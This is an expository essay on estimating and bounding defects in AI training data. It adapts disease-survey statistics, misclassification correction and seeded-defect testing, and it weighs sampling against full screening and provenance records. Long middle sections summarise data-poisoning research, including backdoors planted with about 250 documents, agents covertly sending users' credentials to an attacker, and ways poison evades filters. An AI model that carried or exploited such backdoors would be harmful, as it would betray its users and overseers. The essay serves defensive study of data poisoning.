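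Until the late 1990s, most surveys to show freedom from disease assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, called these assumptions "virtually always invalid" and derived an exact formula that needs neither. Vets can still use it in AusVet's online calculator, *FreeCalc*.

The formula also allows for false positives, which the simple bound leaves out. If *t* is the specificity, a sound unit gets a flag with probability 1 − *t*, and the share of all units that the inspector flags is

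*f* = *sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*).

Even a healthy herd can produce some positive results when the test is imperfect. With a specificity of 98%, a sample of 39 healthy animals has only a 45% chance of containing no positives, so most healthy herds would fail if the survey allowed none. The survey therefore needs a cutpoint, the largest number of positives at which the herd still passes. It works like the acceptance number in a factory plan, except that it allows for false alarms rather than real defects.

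Green's program searches for the smallest suitable plan, starting with a cutpoint of zero positives. It finds the smallest sample that would detect an infected herd often enough, then checks whether a healthy herd would pass often enough. If not, it raises the cutpoint by one and searches again for a larger sample. One of Green's cases is a herd of 50 in which at least 5 animals would be infected if the disease were present. The test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%, and the survey should classify both infected and healthy herds correctly at least 95% of the time. The vet has to test 39 animals and allow 2 positives. If false positives were impossible, testing 23 animals would be enough, even with a lower sensitivity of 95%.

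Green reports that a herd that passes this plan has a 0.9586 probability of being free of disease at that level. That figure is the probability that the plan would detect an infected herd, so Green's wording repeats the IPPC's mistake of treating confidence as the probability of being free.

Green's larger case is a survey for foot-and-mouth disease in a herd of 265, with a design prevalence of 30%. When the test's sensitivity and specificity are both known to be 98%, the vet needs 14 animals and a cutpoint of 1, the same answer Cameron and Baldock gave. When sensitivity is estimated at 93.8% and specificity at 97.1%, and both are uncertain, the vet needs 19 animals and a cutpoint of 2. Johnson and colleagues had calculated 18 animals and the same cutpoint for those inputs.

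Green then varied the amount of evidence behind the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, from 3 earlier test results to 1,000. Having less evidence for either estimate increased the required sample, but uncertainty about sensitivity mattered much less than uncertainty about specificity. This is because sensitivity affects only the infected animals in the sample, whereas specificity affects all the healthy ones, which are usually the majority.

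When defects are rare in training data, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the expected number of flags far more than a larger error in the assumed sensitivity. If 0.1% of documents are defective, a sample of 3,000 contains 3 defects on average, and an inspector with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 2.4 of them. A specificity of 99.9% adds about 3 false flags, for a total of about 5.4. If the true sensitivity is 0.7, the expected total falls by only 0.3. If the true specificity is 99.8%, it rises by about 3, and even a clean corpus produces about 6 flags, more than the analyst expected from the contaminated one. With both values known exactly, telling a corpus with 0.1% defects from a clean one with 95% reliability in each direction takes about 23,300 documents and a cutpoint of 31 flags. With no false flags, it would take about 3,750 documents and a cutpoint of zero.

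### Rechecking every flag

Most disease surveys avoid cutpoints by investigating each positive result. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that surveys usually assume perfect specificity because, when an infection is rare or absent, vets follow up any positive until they confirm it or rule it out. They add that the assumption may fail where the disease is common or where nobody runs a confirmatory test.

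An inspection of training data can use the same method. A person can easily reread three false flags from a sample of 3,000. At a specificity of 99%, the AI model that reads 60,000 documents would produce only about 600 false flags, so a person would have to reread about 1% of the documents. The method requires a reviewer who can settle whether a flagged unit is defective. That is realistic for malicious code or text in the wrong language, but much less so for preference labels on which reasonable people disagree.

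APHIS warns that a procedure with near-perfect specificity will have lower sensitivity, because the extra checks that remove false positives can also remove true ones. If the inspector flags 80% of defects and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, overall sensitivity is 0.72, and the bound for 3,000 clean documents rises from 0.125% to 0.139%. The loss of sensitivity could be much greater for poisoned documents that an attacker has written to look ordinary, because a reviewer who doesn't know why the software flagged one may well decide it was a false alarm.

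The test with known defects should cover the whole procedure, so a planted defect counts as found only if it is still on the list after the recheck. A developer who discards flags at the recheck but divides by the sensitivity of the first stage alone will get a bound that is too low.

### Estimating prevalence from the flags

When an inspector flags many units, an analyst usually wants an estimate of prevalence and not just an upper bound. Solving the equation for *f* gives

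*p* = (*f* + *t* − 1)/(*s* + *t* − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. The numerator is the observed share of units flagged minus the false-positive rate, 1 − *t*, which is the rate at which the inspector flags sound units. The denominator is the rate at which the inspector flags defective units minus the same false-positive rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the inspector does better than random guessing. If the inspector does only slightly better, the denominator is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

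Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied the correction to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give AI agents new abilities. Their automated scanner examined 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces and flagged 26.1% as containing at least one vulnerability. Many of these were signs of carelessness, and only 5.2% of all skills had patterns serious enough to suggest malice. To measure the scanner's accuracy, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, a sensitivity of 82.5%, and passed 129 of the 137 sound ones, a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected prevalence is

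(0.261 + 0.942 − 1)/(0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265,

or 26.5%, with a 95% interval from 23.1% to 30.2%.

The correction is tiny because the scanner's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the estimates are right, it missed about 1,440 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged about 1,330 safe ones. A scanner can therefore get the overall rate almost right while being wrong about thousands of individual skills. How closely the errors cancel depends on prevalence, so the same scanner's overall rate could be far off in a marketplace where vulnerabilities were rarer.

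There are also reasons to doubt the inputs. Liu and colleagues included extra flagged skills in the validation sample so that it would contain enough vulnerable ones. This made vulnerable skills that the scanner had caught more likely to enter the sample than those it had missed, which makes sensitivity look too high. Their reweighting doesn't fix this, because it gives all vulnerable skills the same weight, which cancels out when sensitivity is calculated. The 11 misses were also systematic. Five skills assembled web addresses from fragments, four described malicious actions in innocent language, and two ran code only under certain conditions. If an attacker used these techniques routinely, the scanner's sensitivity would be much lower than 82.5%.

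The formula does worse on rare defects. The scanner flagged prompt injection, meaning instructions that manipulate the agent, in only 0.7% of skills, but the validation results imply that it flagged about 2% of the skills without prompt injection, so the corrected prevalence would be negative. This is likely because the validation sample contained extra flagged skills and the 2% is based on only three or four false positives. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same failure on a film dataset with only three labels for estimating specificity, where three of the four corrected rates were negative.

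Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find pairs of peer-review comments that made similar points, and set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier's positive rate fell below its false-positive rate of 3.2%. This is harmless if readers understand that the method cannot distinguish small rates from zero. In an inspection for poisoned documents, readers could easily mistake the zero for a finding that the corpus is clean.

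In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the Rogan–Gladen formula with prediction-powered inference. In that method, a human labels a random subset, and the analyst calculates how far the AI judge's rate is too high or too low there, then subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that this gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. The advantage is of little use for rare defects, because the random subset may not contain any. If prevalence is 0.1%, a subset of 300 documents has only a 26% chance of containing even one defect, so it usually gives no information about what the judge misses. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use a test made up entirely of known defects, however rare defects are in the corpus.

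The correction assumes that the inspector does equally well on the test and on the corpus. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which discusses the same problem in scoring conversations with AI models, calls this the transport assumption and points out that a larger calibration sample would narrow the interval without removing the assumption.

A buyer who only wants to accept or reject a batch can correct the limit instead of the estimate. The method in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the share of units an imperfect judge would flag at that rate. If the limit is 5% and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the judge would flag 5.9% of the units in a batch exactly at the limit. The buyer can then apply an acceptance plan to the flags with a limit of 5.9%.

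### When the inspector flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the gate flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero if specificity is 100% and negative if it is lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judged rate of 0% cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

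The gate produced this result because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The AI judge's quality assessments did not count. In 220 conversations the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but none caused a failure. The gate's sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero, and running more conversations would not have raised it.

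This seems to contradict the bound derived from 3,000 clean documents, which also starts from zero flags. Part of the difference is that one is an estimate and the other is a bound. For the inspector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and perfect specificity, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0/0.8, or zero, just as it is for the gate. The upper bound of 0.20% is the highest prevalence that would still leave a reasonable chance of a clean sample. It can be calculated with no flags, but it requires a lower limit on sensitivity that is above zero. Finding 24 of 30 known defects provides that limit, and Zhang and colleagues say this kind of independent evidence is missing when all anyone has is the 0%.

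Their gate caught none of 23 defects in one batch, so the lower limit on its sensitivity is zero and prevalence cannot be bounded. In another batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which gives a lower 97.5% limit on sensitivity of about 2.8%. If none of 100 conversations is flagged, the upper bound on the flagged share is 3.6%. Dividing 3.6% by 2.8% gives a prevalence bound of 129%, which is uninformative because prevalence cannot exceed 100%.

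The 2 of 9 also uses the wrong unit, because it counts recurring problems, while a bound on the share of bad conversations needs the probability of flagging one bad conversation. Suppose a problem affects ten conversations and the gate has a 5% chance of flagging each. It will flag at least one of them 40% of the time, so a developer who counted the problem as caught after one flag would record a sensitivity of 0.4 and calculate a bound eight times too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They calculate that if a gate with a sensitivity of about 0.2 reports 10% failures, the true rate could be near 50%, but they treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate because their sensitivity is not per conversation and they never measured specificity. Sensitivity to poisoned documents should likewise be measured per document, since finding one document from an attacker's batch is much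 easier than recognising a particular one.

The human review used as the standard is also imperfect. When two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If the human review misses defects that the inspector also misses, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the bound too low.

An inspector can have a high average sensitivity and still miss every defect of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Dividing a bound by 0.91 would be correct for a collection with the same mix of faults as the test, but if every fault were a skipped check, the grader would flag almost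 none of them. Combining a rule-based checker with a majority vote of AI judges raised detection to 97%, and every fault was caught by at least one of the three methods. This is good evidence for using inspectors with different weaknesses, but only against the kinds of fault inserted in the test.

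## The case for screening everything and recording where data came from

Correcting for misses gives a more realistic bound on the share of a corpus that is defective, but for deliberate poisoning the share may be the wrong thing to bound. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion. A random sample of 3,000 documents has a more than 99.9% chance of containing none of them, in which case the inspector will conclude that prevalence is below 0.1%. That bound is correct, since the true prevalence is about 4,000 times lower, but it is useless if 250 documents are enough to implant a backdoor.

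The alternative to sampling is to run an automatic check, or screen, on every document and record where each one came from and what happened to it before training. Whether this is worth the expense depends largely on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed that much, a sample of 3,000 documents would usually include some of theirs, and sampling would be a reasonable defence.

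### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), with proportionally more text for larger models. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

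The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the model's output became after the trigger; a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 without weakening the attack.

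Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the success of a backdoor that switched the output from English to German depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a trained model to particular tasks. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

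Producing gibberish is simple and does little harm. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, though continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

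The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so an attack with longer documents might need fewer.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned AI agents, which can run commands on a computer, to send the user's credentials to an attacker without mentioning it when a trigger was present. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, even when these examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data had no consistent relation to success.

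The threshold was not sharp. At one setting, four runs that differed only in their random starting point produced backdoors that worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time. The evidence that the poisoned share does not matter is also narrower than in the pretraining study, because the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they used one family of models, one payload and one trigger.

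The proportion of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 installed backdoors also fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, which would make them easier to catch. Otherwise, only 5 of 36 did.

For much simpler models, one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of their inputs, and for a basic type of neural network. The attacker does not need to see the other training examples but must know details such as the size of the training set, the range of the data and the training method. As shown earlier, sampling is almost useless for finding a single defect.

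Automatically checking every example might work better than sampling. The proof for linear classifiers can require an example far outside the normal range of the data, which a simple range check would catch. But less extreme examples also worked in tests on real datasets, and Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a defender could detect them. The proofs also do not show that one document could compromise a large language model.

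### Effects of later training and clean data

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived. With one kind of trigger, the largest agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%.

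Poisoning only 0.0005% of the corpus still had some effect on the largest model. This is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Hu and colleagues trained each lower-rate model only once. Every model in their study also saw the same amount of text, so the results cannot separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its share of the corpus.

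Larger models sometimes retain less of the effect of poisoned data after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poisoned text made models favour one named entity over another, without any trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can correct a general preference but rarely changes behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

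Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own, but when the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. They also found that an attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, which supports counting them, but the count alone did not determine the result. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training a model only on that batch could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

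The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour, the model and the rest of the data, and the experiments give no reason to treat 250 as a universal threshold. They are still good reason to doubt that a larger corpus protects a model by diluting the poison. Without that protection, an upper bound on the poison's prevalence offers little reassurance.

### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

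An inspector would have to examine about 11.9 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, according to the earlier formula. At a minute per document, one person would need about 200,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. This estimate assumes that the inspector would recognise a poisoned document on sight.

Automated inspection is more realistic. An AI model with a sensitivity of 50% would have to check about 23.8 million documents for the same 95% chance of flagging at least one. If it also flagged 0.1% of sound documents, it would produce about 23,800 false flags and, on average, three true ones. A person could reread all the flagged documents in about 400 hours, but the attack would go unnoticed if they dismissed the true flags as false alarms.

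Having the model read the entire corpus would take 42 times as much computing. It would flag about 125 of the poisoned documents and a million sound ones, far too many to reread. But screening everything lets a developer discard every flagged document without proving that each one is defective, and this removes only 0.1% of the corpus.

The harm from false alarms depends on their rate and on which documents they affect. At a rate of 5%, the developer would throw away 50 million sound documents, and a screen that often misjudges one language or subject could remove much of the useful text in that language or on that subject. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that many filters with good detection rates in controlled tests become impractical at scale because they remove too much harmless data.

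Sampling remains practical for smaller datasets. If 750 of the 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a random sample of about 400 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less rigorously than web data, because attackers usually need inside access to alter it. Checking a few hundred examples would improve the vetting with little effort, provided the inspector could recognise the poison.

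### Finding one document and removing enough of them

A developer who finds one poisoned document can look for similar documents, check others from the same source and delay training. Preventing harm without such an investigation is much harder, because the screen itself has to remove enough poisoned documents that too few remain for the attack to work.

The table compares the two tasks for a screen that reads the whole corpus. It sets the limit at 100 surviving documents because attacks with that number failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, although another attack might succeed with fewer.

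| Poisoned documents planted | Sensitivity needed for a 95% chance of flagging at least one | Sensitivity needed to leave 100 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 25,000 | 0.012% | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 0.0012% | 99.96% |

Planting more documents makes an attack easier to detect but harder to remove. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive can plant 250,000. They assume 1,150 tokens per document and calculate that the planted text would total 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. With the 1,680 tokens per document that Souly and colleagues report, it would total 420 million tokens, or 0.00042%.

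The calculation is a good argument against relying on a filter that silently deletes what it flags, but a weaker one against screening with human follow-up, because the same filter would flag 249,750 of the 250,000 planted documents. In a corpus of one billion documents, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about a fifth of the flagged documents would be planted. A person who read 14 flagged documents at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing a planted one. If the attacker planted only 250 documents and the screen had a sensitivity of 50%, the reviewer would have to read about 23,700 flagged documents for the same chance. Developers should therefore review a random sample of the flagged documents as well as discarding them.

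All these figures depend on the screen catching or missing each poisoned document independently. But a screen may miss every document made with one method, just as the clinical grader accepted every skipped laboratory check. Banerjee and Aarne point to Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned responses were lists of numbers, with no German in them. When the content shows no sign of poisoning, information about where it came from may be the only evidence.

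### Tamper-proof records of training data

Provenance is the documented history of a piece of data, including where it came from, when it was collected and how it changed afterwards. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a Forethought research note that he calls rough, covers how AI companies could prevent the most dangerous attacks. His main concern is secret loyalty, where a model covertly works for one person or group. He expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, but he wants companies to develop defences before then.

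Under his preferred plan, companies would track all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody could insert documents without leaving a trace. They could then filter the data before training or keep it to guide later audits of the model. They would also audit every trained model and prevent anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model. His fallback plan omits the data tracking, and he expects it would ultimately not be reliable enough. He suspects that frontier companies currently do little more than audit their models.

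Davidson does not claim to have shown that tracking would work, and he proposes testing it with contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to catch it, with and without data records. If the defenders could win only with full records, companies would need to start building record-keeping infrastructure well before the danger arrives. Even so, he would put about 55% of the research effort into the fallback plan and 40% into the preferred one, because companies may not have tracking in place if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

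For web data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable source address and a timestamp. For synthetic data, they recommend recording which AI model produced each example. This matters for attacks like the one with number lists, because a model can pick up hidden traits from another model's output, especially when both derive from the same original model. They also want developers to log every filter and transformation, store data so that nobody can overwrite it, and require several people to approve any change. Outside suppliers should face extra scrutiny and might provide records of everyone who handled the data.

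An attacker who knows how a filter works can write documents that pass it, and an insider could replace the filter with a weaker version. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filter's workings confidential and planting known malicious samples, because a filter that misses them may have been tampered with. They also ask the US government to run exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, and to publish voluntary security frameworks through the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

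The basic tools for detecting tampering with records already exist. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks against sound-recognition systems, proposes combining hashes, Merkle trees and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the documents, pair by pair, until only one value remains. If a developer signs that value before training, any later addition, removal or edit will produce a value that doesn't match the signed one. An auditor needs only about 30 other hashes, not the whole corpus, to confirm that a document belonged to a corpus of one billion documents.

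Saved records are also useful after training. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team limited to questioning the model failed. The experiment does not show how much of the success came from the data alone. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. A developer who deletes the data loses much of this advantage, because they can't screen it again when better methods appear.

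Complete tracking is expensive, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would slow developers down enough to discourage adoption. Organisations would also have to agree on what to record. According to a University of Southampton policy blog, the UK has capable regulators and standards bodies but no shared framework for securing data provenance.

### Limits of origin records

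The most serious objection to relying on provenance is that an accurate record of a document's origin does not show that its content is sound. If an attacker poisons a web page before a crawler collects it, the record will still give the correct address and time, and the hash will show that the page has not changed since.

Limiting collection to reputable sources helps only partly. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a lone security researcher backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. An origin record would have correctly listed the repositories and could have helped investigators find related files once they suspected an attack, but it would not have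 identified the text as malicious.

Provenance records protect best against people who insert or alter data after collection, including insiders. When data was poisoned on the public web before collection, the records mainly help reviewers use one confirmed find to look for others from the same account, site or date. An attacker can make this harder by spreading poisoned documents across unrelated sources.

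For accidental flaws, what matters is still mostly how common they are. A record can show which contractor labelled an image but not whether the label is right, and screening for wrong labels requires software that can do the labelling task well enough to spot them. A buyer who wants to know whether 1% or 5% of the labels are wrong can use the earlier plan of checking 132 random labels and allowing 3 errors, which takes far less work than tracking every example. Provenance can reduce the follow-up work, since a buyer who finds too many errors can check whether most of them came from one annotator and, if so, relabel only that person's work.

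## Whether the miss rate can be measured for unknown kinds of defect

Provenance records can help a buyer trace a wrong label to the annotator who produced it, but only after someone recognises the label as wrong. Every adjusted bound depends on how often inspectors recognise defects, and a project can measure that rate only with defects it already has. Finding 24 of 30 known defects is good evidence about how often inspectors catch defects like those 30, but it may be very weak evidence about whether they would catch a new kind of data poisoning invented by an attacker. Some people correct bounds for misses, while others prefer to screen everything and track its origins. They disagree mainly about how far such a test result applies to other kinds of defect. Software testers, airport security services and materials engineers have long had the same problem.

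### Seeded defects

A seeded defect is a known defect that a tester places among the units without telling the inspector. Harlan Mills suggested seeding computer programs with errors to estimate how many errors they already contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives essentially this example. A program contains 80 errors of its own, and a tester adds 20. A debugger finds 25 errors, 6 of them seeded. Since the debugger has found 30% of the seeded errors, the 19 original errors found should be about 30% of the original total, which gives an estimate of 63. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been 80, the true number, and with 4 it would have been 105.

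*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) showed how to put correct confidence limits on error estimates made by seeding. The limits allow for chance, but they still assume that seeded and original errors are equally easy to find. According to the Air Force report, this assumption may be false. If some errors are much harder to find than others, the debugger can in practice find only the easier ones, and the estimate covers only those.

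Airports routinely use seeded defects to test baggage screeners, because real weapons are so rare in luggage that a screener's ordinary work gives almost no information about how many they would miss. A threat image projection system inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into some of the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require these systems, and that airports also use them to identify screeners who perform poorly. The projected images sometimes look unrealistic, because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. A screener who learned to spot the artefacts would do better on projected weapons than on real ones, so the measured sensitivity would be too high. The same could happen with seeded poisoned documents if a tester wrote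 them all from one template.

Software researchers have checked how closely seeded errors resemble a program's original ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each typically ran before failing. Both seeded and original errors could be very hard to find, which supports the method. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected an original one.

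*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared errors that engineers had seeded by hand with mutants, which are errors that software generates by simple rules, such as deleting a statement or swapping one arithmetic operator for another. In a program from the European Space Agency with 38 real errors, random sets of 100 tests caught an average of 77% of the real errors and 75% of the mutants. In seven smaller programs, the tests caught a smaller share of the hand-seeded errors than of the mutants, by an average of 22 percentage points.

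Andrews and colleagues conclude that the hand-seeded errors were harder to find than real ones, although they had real errors for only one program. This is partly because the team that first used the seven programs had discarded about 38% of the proposed errors because too many tests caught them. A project that tested its inspectors on such difficult errors would underestimate their sensitivity and set its bound too high, which is safer than setting it too low.

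Even if seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones on average, they may not cover every kind. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 errors that the developers of five open-source programs had fixed. For 73% of them, tests that caught mutants (copies of a program with a small seeded error) also tended to catch the real error. Another 10% would need new or better rules for generating mutants. The remaining 17% had no such link to mutants, which Just and colleagues regard as an inherent limit of the method. Tests that catch every mutant could therefore give no assurance about roughly one in six real errors.

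That proportion may well be optimistic, because developers had found all 357 errors and could reproduce them with a test. The comparison could not include errors that nobody had found.

A gap of 17% matters little for accidental flaws. If an inspector finds 90% of the defects that resemble the seeded ones and none of the other 17%, overall sensitivity is about 75%, and the simple bound from 3,000 clean documents rises from 0.11% to 0.13%. But an attacker who knows what the seeded set lacks can use only the missing kinds of defect, and the inspector will then find none of the poisoned documents.

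A developer who seeds a training corpus with poisoned documents also has to keep careful records in order to remove every one before training. A few hundred left behind might implant the backdoor that the inspection was meant to prevent.

### Detection as a function of flaw size

Materials engineers measure sensitivity separately for different sizes of flaw. An ultrasonic probe might find nearly every 5-millimetre crack in an aircraft part and hardly any half-millimetre ones, so an average over all cracks would depend mostly on which sizes were in the test. In a probability-of-detection trial, inspectors examine test pieces without knowing which are cracked, and analysts plot the share of cracks found against their size. Engineers then look for the smallest crack size that inspectors detect at least 90% of the time, at 95% confidence. They assume a part that passes could still contain a smaller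 crack, and they schedule the next inspection before such a crack could grow to a dangerous length.

The simplest way to support that claim for one size of crack is to test 29 cracks of that size and find them all. If the true probability of detection were 90%, an inspector would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, and if it were lower, a perfect score would be even less likely. Testing 28 cracks is not enough, because 0.9^28 is 5.2%. The calculation is the same as for the zero-defect bound, with missed cracks in place of defective documents.

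An inspector allowed one miss would have to find 45 of 46 cracks. Both this test and the one that requires finding 29 out of 29 are hard to pass. An inspector whose true detection rate is 95% has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so a failed trial does not show that an inspector is bad.

Defects in training data have no general equivalent of crack length, but some kinds of poison do. One way to poison an image is to change its pixels slightly while leaving its label correct, and the largest change allowed to any pixel is a natural measure of size. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested several detection methods on sets of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. One method, Deep k-NN, flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among similar images. Against an attack called Bullseye Polytope, it found 13% of the poisoned images when the limit on pixel changes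 was 8, 35% when it was 16, and 44% when it was 22. These are averages from runs that varied widely, but they rise with the size of the change, much as detection rates for cracks rise with crack length.

The kind of attack mattered about as much as the size of the change. With the limit at 16, Deep k-NN found 17% of the poisoned images from a second attack and 8% from a third. A developer who knew the size of the change but not the attack would still have a poor idea of the method's sensitivity.

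A trial for training data therefore has to test each kind of poison separately, which takes many more seeded documents. To show 90% detection at 95% confidence for each of five kinds, an inspector would have to find all 29 seeded documents of each kind, or 145 in total. If the developer instead seeds 30 documents, 6 of each kind, and the inspector finds them all, the lower 95% limit on sensitivity is about 90% for that mixture but only about 61% for any one kind.

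Neither trial gives any information about a sixth kind. Engineers can estimate how likely they are to find a crack of a size they have not tested, because larger cracks are generally easier to find than smaller ones, but no such ordering exists for attacks.

### Two independent inspectors

An analyst can estimate how many defects were missed, without seeding any, by having two inspectors check the same units independently and counting the defects that both find. Suppose the first inspector finds 40 defects and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The second has then found 60% of the first inspector's 40. If that rate holds for all the defects, the second inspector's 30 are 60% of the total, so there are 50. Together the two have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, which leaves 4 that neither has found.

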